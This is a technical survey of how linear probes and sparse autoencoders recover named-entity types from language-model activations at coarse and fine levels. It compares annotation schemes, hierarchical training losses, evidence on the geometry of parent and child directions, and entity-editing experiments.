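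Guidelines differ on which coarse type facilities belong to. CJVT, a Slovene centre for language resources, publishes guidelines with a MISC type like CoNLL's. They group named buildings with mountains and lakes, but make an exception for Cankarjev dom, a cultural centre in Ljubljana, because it has an organisational structure with a director. OntoNotes may already make this distinction. If its annotators labelled "City Library" according to its use in each sentence, as in Maekawa's adapted guidelines, then the mentions left under FACILITY are buildings, and LOC is the better parent. Facilities make up only about 1% of the training mentions, so the choice will hardly change an overall score, but it could easily change a claim about the "location" direction. Running the probe both ways takes little extra work.

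Six rows end in MISC because it is the class for leftover names, which in CoNLL include nationalities and events. CJVT's guidelines also put products and the titles of books, films and documents in MISC, and the software library described in Docs.rs' *anno 0.8.0* pairs NORP with it. Of the six types, NORP fits MISC least well because it covers more than nationalities. Guidelines from NICT, a Japanese research institute, give "Three Democrats" and "France's Socialist government" as examples of NORP, and an annotator following CoNLL's rules might well see a party in either.

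The merged class is also unbalanced. Works of art, events, products, languages and laws have about 2,900 training mentions in total. Nationalities probably outnumber all of these combined, in which case a probe's MISC row will mostly separate words like "Italian" from everything else. The original labels are still in the file, so recall on MISC can easily be reported separately for each of its six parts.

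Labelling dates and numbers as O, as CoNLL's rules require, changes which tokens count as entities, when the experiment should change only how finely the entities are divided. A cleaner design removes the seven value types from every version and compares eleven name types with four. For a span probe, this means deleting those mentions, and for a token probe, leaving their tokens out of the loss, so that "Sunday" doesn't count for or against any type. A version with the values labelled O is worth adding only for comparison with published CoNLL scores.

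### Inventories that do not nest

Even a careful table mapping fine types to coarse ones assumes that each fine type lies wholly inside one coarse type. An experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests how much it matters when this assumption is false. They trained a tagger for Few-NERD's 66 fine types on very few labelled examples, supplemented by two large corpora with coarse labels, CoNLL-2003 and OntoNotes. The tagger was RoBERTa-large (2019), and they updated its weights during training, so the results are about labels rather than frozen activations.

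The shares M(f,c) let one model learn from both kinds of label. The model outputs a probability P(f) for each fine type, and the probability of a coarse type is

P(c) = Σ_f M(f,c) · P(f)

When a mention in a coarse corpus is labelled ORG, training raises the combined probability of the fine types that map to ORG, without favouring any of them. Keeping only the most frequent coarse type in each row of the matrix M worked best. Adjusting the matrix during training lowered F1 from 56.3% to 53.3%. A table that assigns each fine type to one coarse type is therefore a good approximation at the level of whole types.

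Individual mentions cause trouble because "Microsoft" in a financial document can be a company or a stock, and neither type contains the other. Lee and colleagues therefore filtered the coarse labels. They trained a first model on the fine labels alone, ran it on the coarse corpora, and kept a coarse label only where it agreed with the model's summed prediction. The table gives F1 on Few-NERD's fine types for different numbers of training examples per type.

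| Training labels | 10 examples | 20 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine only | 29.1% | 41.4% | 54.2% |
| Fine and all coarse | 41.4% | 43.9% | 55.1% |
| Fine and filtered coarse | 45.0% | 51.1% | 57.2% |

With 100 examples per fine type, adding all the coarse labels raised F1 by one point, and filtering out some of them raised it by two more. When Lee and colleagues repeated this with Few-NERD's own coarse labels, which contain its fine types by design, the filter raised F1 only from 56.5% to 56.6%. Most of its benefit in the main experiment therefore probably came from removing conflicts between annotation schemes. They also tested the pair in the conversion table, with CoNLL as the coarse corpus and 100 examples of each OntoNotes type. F1 was 75.2% without CoNLL, 78.2% with all of its labels and 80.4% with the filtered ones.

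The filter is imprecise, since it also discards compatible labels that the first model got wrong. Across types, the share of labels it removed correlated only weakly (0.29) with the improvement in F1. Lee and colleagues' examples are more informative than this correlation. In "the Palestinian rebellion", OntoNotes marks "Palestinian" as NORP, while the model trained on Few-NERD marks "Palestinian rebellion" as an event. In a phrase about the Lockerbie trial, OntoNotes marks the town and the model marks the trial. OntoNotes labels "All-star" as O, while the model labels it as an event. A child-to-parent table cannot fix these cases, because the two schemes differ on which words form the entity. This is the best argument for merging labels within one corpus, where the spans cannot conflict.

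### Training on two levels at once

There are several ways to train a probe on mentions labelled at two levels. They differ most in how they handle mentions with no fine label, of which OntoNotes-89 has many. The table shows each method's loss for a mention labelled "athlete", whose parent is "person", and how the method treats a mention labelled only "person".

| Training choice | Loss for "athlete" | A mention labelled only "person" |
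|---|---|---|
| Flat coarse probe | −log P(person) | complete; nothing is missing |
| Flat fine probe, children summed | −log P(athlete) | has no target; drop it, or use −log of the summed children |
| One probe per level | −log P₁(person) − log P₂(athlete) | trains only the first probe |
| Yes/no outputs, ancestors added | "yes" for person and athlete, "no" for all other types | counts as a "no" for every child of person |
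| UFET's loss by level | yes/no losses, only at levels that have a label | trains only the general level |
| Hierarchy-aware cross-entropy | −log P(person) − d · log P(athlete given person) | can use −log P(person) |

#### Summing the children

A flat fine probe has one softmax over all the fine types, and the probability of a parent is the sum over its children:

P(c) = Σ_{f under c} P(f)

Summing the probabilities of child types can give a different parent type from taking the parent of the most likely child. For example, if the probe gives athlete 0.30, politician 0.25, company 0.35 and sports team 0.10, the most likely child is company, whose parent is organisation, but summing gives person, with 0.55. Papers use both rules, so a reported score may depend on which one the paper used. With summing, the boundary between parent types is generally curved, even though the probe's boundaries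 between child types are linear.

Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2026), in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, show how the fine loss relates to the coarse one. Since P(f) equals P(c) times the probability of f given c,

−log P(f) = −log P(c) − log [P(f) / P(c)]

The first term is the coarse loss. The second, which they call the intra-class loss, penalises confusion between siblings. If the mention in the example is an athlete, the fine loss is −log 0.30 ≈ 1.20. About half of that (0.60) comes from uncertainty about whether the mention is a person, and the other half from uncertainty about which kind of person.

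A mention with only a coarse label c can still be used in this scheme by setting its loss to −log P(c), as Lee and colleagues do with their coarse corpora. This assumes that the true fine type is one of c's children. The assumption is false for a bystander in a news story who is not an athlete, a politician or any other listed type of person, so the inventory needs an "other person" type.

#### One probe per level

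Separate probes avoid that problem because each learns only from mentions with a label at its own level. However, their predictions can conflict, as when one probe labels a mention "person" and the other labels it "company".

Awasthy, Moon and colleagues (2020) built a tagger on this plan in *Cascaded Models for Better Fine-Grained Named Entity Recognition*, again updating the language models rather than probing them. One model finds mentions and sorts them into nine coarse types. A second assigns each mention one of 187 types with up to three levels, such as "per.politician.governor". Together they reached an F1 of 61.6%, against 42% for a single model trained directly on the fine types. Most of that gap may come from the training data rather than the hierarchy, since the fine labels covered only about 118 training documents, while the coarse model could learn from as many as 1.4 million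 tokens in three languages.

Awasthy and colleagues' scoring method applies to probes more readily than their headline figure does. They scored one fine prediction per mention at all three levels. When the correct boundaries and coarse type were written into the input text on either side of the mention, the second model was right 94.2% of the time at the first level, 77.1% at the second and 68.8% at the third. So in about 6% of cases it predicted a type outside the coarse type it was given. They also tried allowing only the children of the given coarse type, or letting the model override that type when it was very confident.

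The two-stage design also works better on partly annotated text. A probe that classifies given mentions uses only the marked names, whereas a token probe treats unmarked names as O.

#### Yes/no outputs

With independent outputs, each type t has its own sigmoid probability p_t and the loss is

−Σ_t [y_t · log p_t + (1 − y_t) · log(1 − p_t)]

where y_t is 1 if the mention has type t and 0 if not. Adding ancestors means setting y_t to 1 for "person" wherever it is 1 for "athlete". Without this step, athletes whose annotation omits the coarse type would be negative examples for "person".

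Adding ancestors to the labels does not guarantee that the outputs respect the hierarchy. Nothing prevents such a probe from giving "athlete" 0.7 and "person" 0.4. Li, Yin and Chen (2022), in *Ultra-fine Entity Typing with Indirect Supervision from Natural Language Inference*, train for consistency directly. Their system turns each type into a sentence, such as "London is a city", and uses a model that scores how strongly one sentence implies another. One part of the loss is

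max(0, e(wrong) − e(right) + γ)

where e(right) is the score for "London is a city" implying "London is a location", e(wrong) is the score for a randomly drawn type in place of "location", and γ is a margin. A linear probe has no sentences to compare, but a penalty of max(0, p_athlete − p_person) would serve the same purpose.

UFET has no tree, so Li and colleagues pair labels from its three groups. For example, Mike Tyson is a boxer, a sportsman and a person, and each finer label implies the coarser ones. This works only when the labels describe the entity in the same way. In one annotated example from Choi and colleagues, the labels for "we" include "organization" and "socialist", and pairing those two would teach the system that a socialist is an organisation.

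Li and colleagues' method is less affected by missing labels than an ordinary yes/no probe because it draws negative types at random from those the annotators did not choose. If a mention's labels omit twenty valid types from a vocabulary of 10,331, a random draw picks one of them about once in 500 times, whereas the ordinary loss counts all twenty as wrong.

#### Updating only the levels that have a label

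Choi and colleagues deal with missing labels by switching off part of the loss:

J = 1_general · J_general + 1_fine · J_fine + 1_ultra · J_ultra

Each J on the right is the yes/no loss summed over one of UFET's three groups of types, and the factor before it is 1 if the mention has at least one label in that group and 0 otherwise. They needed this factor for their automatic head-word labels. A mention labelled "inventor" in this way has only an ultra-fine label, so the ordinary loss would push down the probability of "person". Their loss skips the general and fine types for this mention. Within the ultra-fine group, a missing label still counts as a negative, so the loss still pushes down the probability of "scientist".

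On OntoNotes-89 they dropped this loss and added ancestors, reasoning that few labels are missing once every label's ancestors are included. Adding ancestors fills in missing parent types, but missing child types still count as negatives. For a probe on OntoNotes-89 it makes more sense to add ancestors and also switch off the loss at any level without a label. The drawback is that the "athlete" output is then never trained on people who have no finer type, and will tend to predict "athlete" too often for them.

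#### Weighting the levels

Chan, D'Ascenzo and Cultrera di Montesano (2026), in *When Labels Have Structure*, propose a loss for image classifiers that trains both levels through one softmax. The softmax has an output for every type, parents included, and the total for a parent is its own probability plus those of its descendants. The target is also spread over the hierarchy. In a tree with two levels, the fine type gets a share d of it and the parent gets 1 − d, which gives

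−d · log P(athlete) − (1 − d) · log P(person)

This rearranges to −log P(person) − d · log [P(athlete) / P(person)], which is Pirovano and colleagues' decomposition with a weight d on the second term. They suggest this objective at the end of their paper but do not test it. At d = 1 it is the flat fine loss, and as d approaches 0 only the coarse loss remains.

Because "person" has its own output, someone who fits none of the finer types can still be labelled "person". Chan and colleagues assume that every training image has a label at the finest level, but they adapted the method from work on cell types, where some cells have only a general label, such as "T cell", and others have a more specific one. OntoNotes-89 has the same mix of general and specific labels.

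### Fine training for coarse prediction

There is evidence that training on fine types can raise accuracy on coarse ones, but nearly all of this evidence comes from images.

The experiment closest to an entity-type probe is in *Hypernym Bias* (Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin, 2025). The paper trained linear probes on the frozen activations of ResNet-18, a small image classifier, using ten images for each of the 1,000 classes in the ImageNet collection. It trained one set of probes on the 1,000 classes and another on only three broad groups (artifacts, animals and everything else), then tested both on predicting the broad group.

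| Layer | Trained on 3 groups | Trained on 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.4% | 73.2% |
| 2 | 77.9% | 79.6% |
| 3 | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 93.4% | 95.5% |
| Output scores | 92.6% | 95.8% |

The probes trained on fine labels outperformed those trained on coarse labels at every layer, with about a third fewer errors at layer 4. But ResNet-18 had been trained to separate exactly these 1,000 classes, which probably makes the fine labels unusually well suited to its last layers. Nobody trained a language model on Few-NERD's types in that way. The fine probe also had 1,000 rows of weights where the coarse one had three, so some of the gain may come from its greater flexibility rather than from the information in the labels.

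#### When it fails

Pirovano and colleagues studied when training on fine labels helps, and found that it often doesn't. They divided eight classes from standard image collections into two groups of four, then trained small networks with about the same number of weights on either the eight classes or the two groups. Training on the eight classes worked better when there were few images relative to the size of the network. With more images, training on the two groups worked as well and then better. The same reversal appeared in a non-image task, predicting forest types from map data.

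The grouping also mattered. Fine training never helped when the task was to tell cats and dogs from cars and trucks, because a network can separate animals from vehicles without distinguishing cats from dogs. It helped consistently when cats were grouped with trucks and dogs with cars, because the network then has to tell the four classes apart anyway. Pirovano and colleagues say the first case has high boundary redundancy, meaning that many of the boundaries between fine classes are useless for the coarse task. They have no general way to measure this redundancy, so they used a linear classifier's accuracy on the coarse task as a proxy. Across different groupings of the same eight classes, fine training tended to help less when this accuracy was higher (a correlation of −0.62).

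For entity types, this suggests that fine labels would help little in separating "person" from "location", which resembles separating animals from vehicles. If fine labels help at all, they should help with MISC, which is more like a class that combines cats with trucks. The amount of data may reduce any benefit, however. A four-type span probe on Llama-3.2-1B has about 8,000 weights, and OntoNotes has tens of thousands of mentions to fit them, so training on the whole corpus is closer to the conditions in which the advantage faded. These are guesses by analogy. Pirovano and colleagues did not test transformers, and the trend partly reversed when they moved from small networks to AlexNet, a much larger one.

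Chan and colleagues compared their weighted loss with ordinary cross-entropy. When they trained linear classifiers on frozen features from DINOv2-Large, a large image model, the weighted loss raised accuracy on the finest classes from 53.9% to 59.0% for aircraft and from 83.5% to 85.0% for birds. The gains at the parent level come from a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, where the weighted loss did at least as well as cross-entropy on 59 of 70 aircraft families. The cross-entropy baseline was also trained on fine labels in both experiments, so neither compares fine training with coarse training.

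The learning rates make the probe results even harder to interpret. On the aircraft data, ordinary cross-entropy improved steadily from 36.3% to 53.9% as Chan and colleagues raised its learning rate to the standard value, the highest they tried for it. Their own loss scored best at five times that rate. At the standard rate it reached at most 52.7%, slightly below cross-entropy. The rates differ because the new loss gives a weaker signal at the finest level and needs larger steps to compensate. But a linear probe that is still improving as its learning rate rises has not finished training, and some of the five-point difference may come from that.

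#### Evidence from text

In their one test on text, Malashin and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 classes such as artist, athlete and company. They then grouped the classes into five parent types. The error rate was 0.67% on the 14 classes, 0.37% on the five parent types and 0.48% on random groups of the same sizes, so errors tended to stay within a parent type. They did not train a model on the five parent types alone, which leaves the main question open.

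Choi and colleagues' results suggest more directly that even a huge supply of fine labels does little for coarse prediction. Nearly all of their head-word labels are ultra-fine. Removing the head-word labels from the training data cut F1 on ultra-fine types from 14.6% to 8.5%, but on general types such as "person" and "location" only from 61.0% to 60.7%. This was despite all the types sharing one network, through which fine labels could have improved coarse prediction. In a linear probe with yes/no outputs, the types share no weights, so fine labels cannot improve the weights for "person". A probe can benefit from fine labels only if it uses a softmax and sums the probabilities of each coarse type's children.

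None of these works compares coarse and fine training on the same frozen activations of a language model. The relabelled OntoNotes data would make this easy to do with three probes: one with four rows trained on the coarse labels, one with eleven rows trained on the fine labels, and a control with eleven rows trained on only the coarse labels. The outputs of both eleven-row probes are summed within each coarse type, after training for the fine-trained probe and within the loss for the control. Comparing the control with the four-row probe shows the effect of the extra rows, and comparing it with the fine-trained probe shows the effect of the fine labels. The control's rows need random starting values, because rows under the same parent stay identical if they start identical. It also needs several such starts, because its loss can have more than one minimum.

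PERSON and ORGANIZATION have no siblings in the conversion table, so any advantage from training on fine labels should appear in LOC, which has three children, and especially in MISC, which has six. Few-NERD would be a harder test because its parents average about eight children. Running both tests with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 mentions would show whether the advantage shrinks with more data, as it did for images.

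## Which directions a probe recovers from coarse and from fine labels

Two probes can recognise persons equally well using different directions. This matters to anyone who wants to use the direction itself, for instance by adding it to the activations to change a model's output. Some differences between coarse and fine directions follow from algebra and hold for any model. Others depend on how language models arrange types, which researchers still dispute.

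### How many directions an inventory allows

A softmax probe's predictions depend only on the differences between its weight rows, and with K types, K − 1 of those differences determine all the others. With CoNLL's four types, for example, w_person − w_misc, w_location − w_misc and w_organisation − w_misc are enough, since subtracting the second from the first gives w_person − w_location. The probe therefore has at most three independent contrasts, or four if O is added as a class.

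| Inventory | Most independent contrasts | With O |
|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | 3 | 4 |
| Few-NERD, coarse types | 7 | 8 |
| OntoNotes-18 | 17 | 18 |
| Few-NERD, fine types | 65 | 66 |

In a probe with yes/no outputs every row counts separately, so the limit there is K.

When each fine type belongs to one coarse type, some contrasts separate the coarse types and the rest separate siblings, the fine types that share a parent. Of Few-NERD's 65 fine contrasts, seven separate the eight parents and 58 separate siblings. The OntoNotes conversion without dates and numbers has eleven types and ten contrasts: three between the CoNLL types, two within LOC and five within MISC. A coarse probe has no outputs for the sibling contrasts, even if it scores well.

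UFET has a different limit, because its probe has more rows than the activations have dimensions. Activations in Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model from Meta, have 4,096 dimensions, so at most 4,096 of the 10,331 rows can be linearly independent, and at least 6,235 must be combinations of the others. Training on the hand-labelled data lowers the limit further. Each training step adds multiples of the training activations to a row, so rows that start at zero stay in the space those activations span. With about 2,000 training mentions, that space has at most about 2,000 dimensions.

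A probe can tell a hundred types apart using only two dimensions if the types are spaced around a circle, because each type gets the highest score at its own place on the circle. But the scores can't vary independently, because moving towards one type also moves towards its neighbours. A separate row for "goalkeeper" in the probe is therefore no evidence that the model has a separate dimension for goalkeepers.

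### Coarse directions depend on the corpus

The average activation of all persons is the average over the kinds of person, weighted by how common each kind is:

μ_person = Σ_f π_f · μ_f

where π_f is the share of person mentions that have fine type f, and μ_f is their mean activation. If a corpus has more athletes, the mean for "person" moves towards the athletes, although the model is the same.

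A toy case in two dimensions shows the size of the effect. The mean is (2, 1) for athletes, (2, −1) for politicians and (−2, 0) for cities. Each group has variance 1 in every direction, and persons and cities are equally common. The first axis separates persons from cities, and the second separates athletes from politicians.

Subtracting the city mean from the person mean gives a simple person-city direction. Fisher's linear discriminant also corrects for the spread within each class. Its direction is S⁻¹(μ_person − μ_city), where S is the average covariance within the two classes. A trained linear probe should usually end up close to the Fisher direction.

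| Athletes among persons | Difference of means | Fisher direction | Angle of the Fisher direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | 0° |
| 70% | (4, 0.4) | (4, 0.28) | 4° |
| 90% | (4, 0.8) | (4, 0.68) | 10° |
| 100% | (4, 1) | (4, 1) | 14° |

With equal numbers of athletes and politicians, the direction that separates persons from cities has no component along the second axis, where athletes and politicians differ. With 90% athletes, the person mean is 0.9 · (2, 1) + 0.1 · (2, −1) = (2, 0.8), and the difference between the person and city means is (4, 0.8). The Fisher direction also takes into account the variance within each class. Athletes and politicians lie 2 apart on the second axis, which adds 0.9 · 0.1 · 2² = 0.36 to the persons' variance on that axis and brings it to 1.36. The average of this and the cities' variance of 1 is 1.18, so the second component of the Fisher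 direction is 0.8 / 1.18 ≈ 0.68.

Along (4, 0.68), the average athlete scores 8.68 and the average politician 7.32. This gap comes entirely from the corpus, but someone reading the scores might conclude that the model represents athletes as more typical persons. A second corpus with 90% politicians would give (4, −0.68), about 19° from the first direction.

A fine probe avoids this problem in the toy case. Its ideal rows are the three means, and the shares of the types affect only the constants b. The athlete-city contrast is (4, 1) whether athletes are common or rare, apart from noise when there are few examples. But the same problem occurs one level down, because the "athlete" row depends on the mix of tennis players and footballers.

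If all fine types have the same covariance, a coarse Fisher direction always lies in the space spanned by the fine probe's contrasts. This is because the difference between parent means is a combination of differences between child means, and the extra variance from pooling children under one parent lies along those differences too. The proportions of fine types in the corpus determine where in that space the coarse direction points.

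Ding and colleagues deliberately made the frequencies of entity types in Few-NERD more even, so a "person" direction learned from Few-NERD may differ from one learned from ordinary news, even in the same model and layer.

### Summed fine types have a curved boundary

Adding up the probabilities of a parent's children, one of the training options described earlier, avoids choosing a single parent direction. If s_f = w_f·h + b_f is the score of fine type f, the score of the parent is

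S_person = log Σ_f exp(s_f)

with the sum running over the kinds of person. This function is called log-sum-exp. It stays close to the largest of the child scores, so a mention gets a high "person" score if it looks like an athlete or like a politician.

For the toy case with equal numbers of athletes and politicians, the log-odds of person against city are

4x₁ + log cosh(x₂) − 0.5

where x₁ and x₂ are the two coordinates. The boundary is where this equals zero. It crosses the first axis at x₁ = 0.125 and bends back to about −0.21 at x₂ = ±2, curving around the cities. A four-type probe, whose boundaries are all flat, cannot reproduce it. It loses almost no accuracy here, because persons and cities are far apart.

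The curve also means that the parent has no fixed direction. At any point h, the direction in which S_person rises fastest is

Σ_f P(f | person, h) · w_f

which is the average of the child rows, weighted by how likely each child is at that point. Near the athletes it is mostly the athlete row, and near the politicians mostly the politician row. Only a parent with a single child keeps the same direction everywhere. In the OntoNotes conversion, the summed boundary between PERSON and ORGANIZATION is therefore flat, while boundaries with LOC or MISC generally curve. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, use the same formula in a probe that has to invent its own subtypes.

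#### Mixed classes such as MISC

A flat boundary can fail badly when the fine types within a coarse class have little in common. Suppose persons lie around 0 on a line, nationalities around 3 and events around −3, each with variance 1, and MISC consists of equal numbers of nationalities and events. Persons and MISC then both have mean 0, so there is no Fisher direction. If the two classes are equally common, the best single threshold gets about 30% of mentions wrong, because it misclassifies nearly all the nationalities or nearly all the events. Summing the probabilities of the two fine types gives a threshold on each side and about 9% errors. Pirovano and colleagues built a more extreme case from four concentric circles of points with alternating coarse labels, so no straight line separates the two classes.

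Activations with thousands of dimensions rarely make such a failure unavoidable, because a probe can add up six separate axes, one for each of MISC's children, into a "MISC direction". Leaving one child, such as works of art, out of training tests whether the children share anything along that direction. If the row learned from the other five still scores works of art above persons and places, works of art have something in common with those five; if not, the row is a sum of separate directions.

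There is some evidence that models do not group these types as CoNLL does. When Michael and colleagues let their probe form its own groups on BERT, it put nationalities together with people and countries, which CoNLL labels MISC, PER and LOC respectively.

### Are parent and child directions orthogonal?

In the balanced toy case, the step from "person" to "athlete" is at right angles to the person-city direction. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) argues that this generally holds in language models.

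Their argument concerns the network's last step, where the model scores possible next words by comparing its final activation with one vector per vocabulary token, called the token's unembedding. They define a concept by its set of tokens, so "mammal" is a child of "animal" if every mammal word is also an animal word. A direction represents "animal" only if adding it to the activation makes animal words more likely without changing anything else, such as how likely mammal words are relative to bird words.

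From this definition they prove that

ℓ_parent · (ℓ_child − ℓ_parent) = 0

where ℓ is the vector for a concept. The difference ℓ_child − ℓ_parent represents the contrast between mammals and other animals. If it were not at right angles to ℓ_animal, adding ℓ_animal would shift that contrast, which the definition rules out. The vector for a child is then the parent's vector plus a refinement perpendicular to it.

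The proof assumes that such vectors exist and that angles are measured in a special coordinate system. Park and colleagues approximate that system by whitening the unembeddings, or rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. Without whitening, the cosines between parents and refinements are not close to zero.

#### The tests

Park and colleagues estimated vectors for more than 900 WordNet concepts, using Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B. The estimates generalised to words held out from fitting. The cosine between the parent concept's vector, ℓ_parent, and its difference from the child's vector, ℓ_child − ℓ_parent, was close to zero for most concepts, but far from zero when a randomly chosen concept replaced the parent.

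They also added the direction from one parent type to another and measured how much this changed the model's preference between pairs of words. Adding the direction from "scientist" to "contestant" raised the log-odds of contestant words over scientist words by 14.4 on average. It changed the log-odds between "athlete" and "player", two kinds of contestant, by only −0.15, with a standard deviation of 1.14.

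This test is not fully independent, because it measures the same geometry a second time. The final step is linear, so the change equals the dot product of the added direction with the difference between two unembeddings, whatever text the model has read. The vectors also came from all the available words, including those used to measure the effect.

#### The objection from high dimensions

*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the analysis with emotions and with categories of about a hundred random words each, and the plots looked much the same. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a longer version for the 2025 blog track of the ICLR conference, calls the original results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

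Two random directions in n dimensions have a cosine of about 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. For Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 dimensions, that is 0.022. Whitening pushes the token vectors further towards right angles. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* illustrates the consequence with six tokens, a to f, whose vectors are exactly orthogonal. It calls a, b and c "bleggs" and calls a alone a "lant". Both words are meaningless, but if each concept's vector is the average of its tokens, then

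ℓ_blegg · ℓ_lant = 1/3 and ℓ_blegg · ℓ_blegg = 1/3

so ℓ_blegg is orthogonal to ℓ_lant − ℓ_blegg, as the theorem requires. (The post adds the token vectors instead of averaging them. That gives 1 − 3 = −2, so the parent-child relation fails, but averaging repairs the example.) The post also found the same geometry with random, untrained unembeddings.

High dimension is only part of the explanation. Two unrelated vectors u and v of equal length are nearly orthogonal, but the cosine between v and u − v is about −0.71, which is why the random parents scored far from zero. The bleggs score zero because the child's token is also one of the parent's tokens, which makes the inner products u · v and v · v equal.

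Park and colleagues accept this point in the revised version of their paper and prove that nested sets of random vectors also give orthogonality. In a comment on the LessWrong post, one of them corrects its best-known example, a plot of joy against sadness that was made without estimating a vector for joy. When both vectors are estimated, the cosine between the sadness vector and the difference of the two is 0.68, far from the 0 that orthogonal vectors would give.

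To break the nesting, each concept was then estimated from its own random 70% of tokens. The cosine moved to about −0.2 with shuffled unembeddings but stayed near zero with the real ones.

The size of that shift can be calculated for averages of random vectors. If r is the child's share of the parent's tokens, independent 70% samples give an expected cosine of −0.3 / √(1/r − 0.4), or about −0.19 for r = 1/3 and −0.24 for r = 1/2. The parent's vector contains sampling noise, which adds to its dot product with itself but only partly to its dot product with the child's vector. The vectors for real animal words share a large component, so the noise matters much less for them.

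The control therefore shows that the words for a concept share a component. It is weaker evidence that the angle between parent and refinement is special, because shuffling destroys the shared component as well as any relation between them. An unrelated refinement would also be nearly perpendicular to its parent in 2,048 dimensions. A better control would keep each parent's shared component and replace the refinements with random vectors of the same length.

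#### An explanation from word statistics

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) offer a third account, in which the geometry is real but needs no special mechanism. They start by observing that words close together in WordNet appear near each other in text more often. For example, "tree" occurs with "plant" more than with "organism". In their data, the normalised co-occurrence of two words falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between them in WordNet.

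Word2vec builds word embeddings from the leading eigenvectors of a matrix of word co-occurrences. Nava and Wyart prove that, on an idealised tree with two branches at each node, the first eigenvector depends only on a word's depth. Among the leading eigenvectors that separate branches, those for broad splits come before those for finer ones. In their example of seven words for organisms, one direction separates plants from animals, and the next two separate flowers from trees and birds from fish. Their fitted curve implies eigenvalues of about 2.7 for the broad split and 1.8 for the finer ones.

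They found this pattern in word2vec vectors and in Gemma 2B's unembeddings, across many small trees from WordNet. They also ran Park and colleagues' orthogonality test on vectors computed from the fitted curve alone. The cosines were again close to zero, though not exactly zero even without noise.

If word statistics make the "person" and "athlete" directions nearly orthogonal, that angle is not evidence that the model has a mechanism for handling hierarchies. The angle may not even depend on context. A lexical baseline might show the same angles, so anyone reporting angles from a probe should also compute them for the baseline.

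Park and colleagues and Nava and Wyart both studied single words at the output layer, and Park and colleagues say that their way of choosing coordinates works only at that layer. Entity-type probes usually read middle layers and handle names of several tokens, so neither study establishes which directions these probes recover from coarse and fine labels.

### Entity hierarchies in the middle layers

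Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied named entities in the middle layers of four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One of their hierarchies goes from Lionel Messi to soccer player to athlete. They kept only relations that the model identified correctly in a multiple-choice test.

They compared three ways of finding a direction for each parent. The first takes the mean activation of the parent's children. The second trains a support vector machine, a linear classifier similar to a probe. The third, their own, approximates the model's computation from the child's activation to the parent's name with a linear map, and runs that map backwards. For each method they measured how often the directions identified the right parent, and how often adding the difference between two parents' directions made the new parent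 more probable than the old one. These are averages over five subject areas for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Right parent identified | Edit succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the children | 40% | 16% |
| Support vector machine | 55% | 35% |
| Linear map, reversed | 75% | 56% |

Random directions of the same length succeeded 0.14% of the time. So training a classifier on labels can find directions that affect the model, but on this evidence it does not find the most effective ones. The support vector machine even had the advantage of training on some of the test data, because it cannot predict parents it has never seen.

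An edit counts as a success if the new parent ranks above the old one, which is a modest standard. With the reversed map, the new parent ranked first overall in 31% of cases, up from 1% before the edit.

A type can be read accurately even when edits often fail to change it. On Qwen3 14B, the reversed map identified the right parent for persons 85% of the time, but edits succeeded only 25% of the time. On Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 92% and 69%. The persons data had only 224 people before filtering, so modest differences between models may not mean much.

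Directions that worked for editing were specific to their subject area. Maps trained on one area often identified parents in another, but edits with them succeeded much less often. This is a reason to doubt that one general "parent" direction covers people, places and organisations.

Sakata and colleagues also tested whether changing a direct parent affects the levels above it. If an edit moves Tokyo from Japan to France, the region should change to Western Europe and the continent to Europe. If it moves Tokyo to China, both should stay the same. For places, when all three levels should have changed, the reversed map changed the country in 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%. When the higher levels should have stayed the same, they did about 85% of the time.

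The mean of the children preserved higher levels slightly better, at 86% to 87%, but mostly because its edits had so little effect. It changed the country in only 12% of the cases where everything had to change. A test for unwanted effects on other types is therefore not very informative unless the intended effect has occurred.

Edits to the country changed the continent more often than they changed the country itself. This may be because the direction for a country contains a component for its continent, as Park and colleagues' account suggests, but Sakata and colleagues do not establish that mechanism.

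### Features that split and absorb one another

Sparse autoencoders learn directions without labels. They approximate each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, has an encoder that determines when it is active and a decoder vector that it then adds to the sum. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises latents for being active. Researchers often name a latent, for example "athlete", after looking at the text on which it is most active.

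A larger dictionary often has several specific latents where a smaller one has a single general latent. This is called feature splitting, and it resembles replacing the label "person" with its subtypes. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) gives an example from Gemma-2-2B, where one latent responds to words starting with a lowercase "l" and another to words starting with a capital "L". Both latents are easy to interpret, so the split does little harm.

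Absorption is a more serious problem. It arises when one feature always accompanies another, as "person" accompanies "athlete". The dictionary can represent an athlete with two active latents, one for each feature, or it can include "person" in the decoder vector of the "athlete" latent and leave the "person" latent inactive. The second option gives an equally good reconstruction with a lower penalty. If the two features are perpendicular unit vectors and the decoder vectors also have length 1, the total activity falls from 2 to √2 ≈ 1.41.

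Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by training an autoencoder on four artificial features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. They then let the second feature occur only with the first. The first latent responded to the first feature only when the second was absent, and the second latent's decoder vector became the sum of the two features' directions.

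In Gemma-2-2B, a latent for "starts with S" scored an F1 of 0.81 but stayed inactive on the word "short". A latent for the word "short" responded instead. Its decoder vector had a cosine of only 0.12 with a linear probe's direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much along that direction. Switching it off strongly reduced the model's tendency to give "S" as the first letter. Switching it off had almost no effect once the part of it along the probe's direction had been removed.

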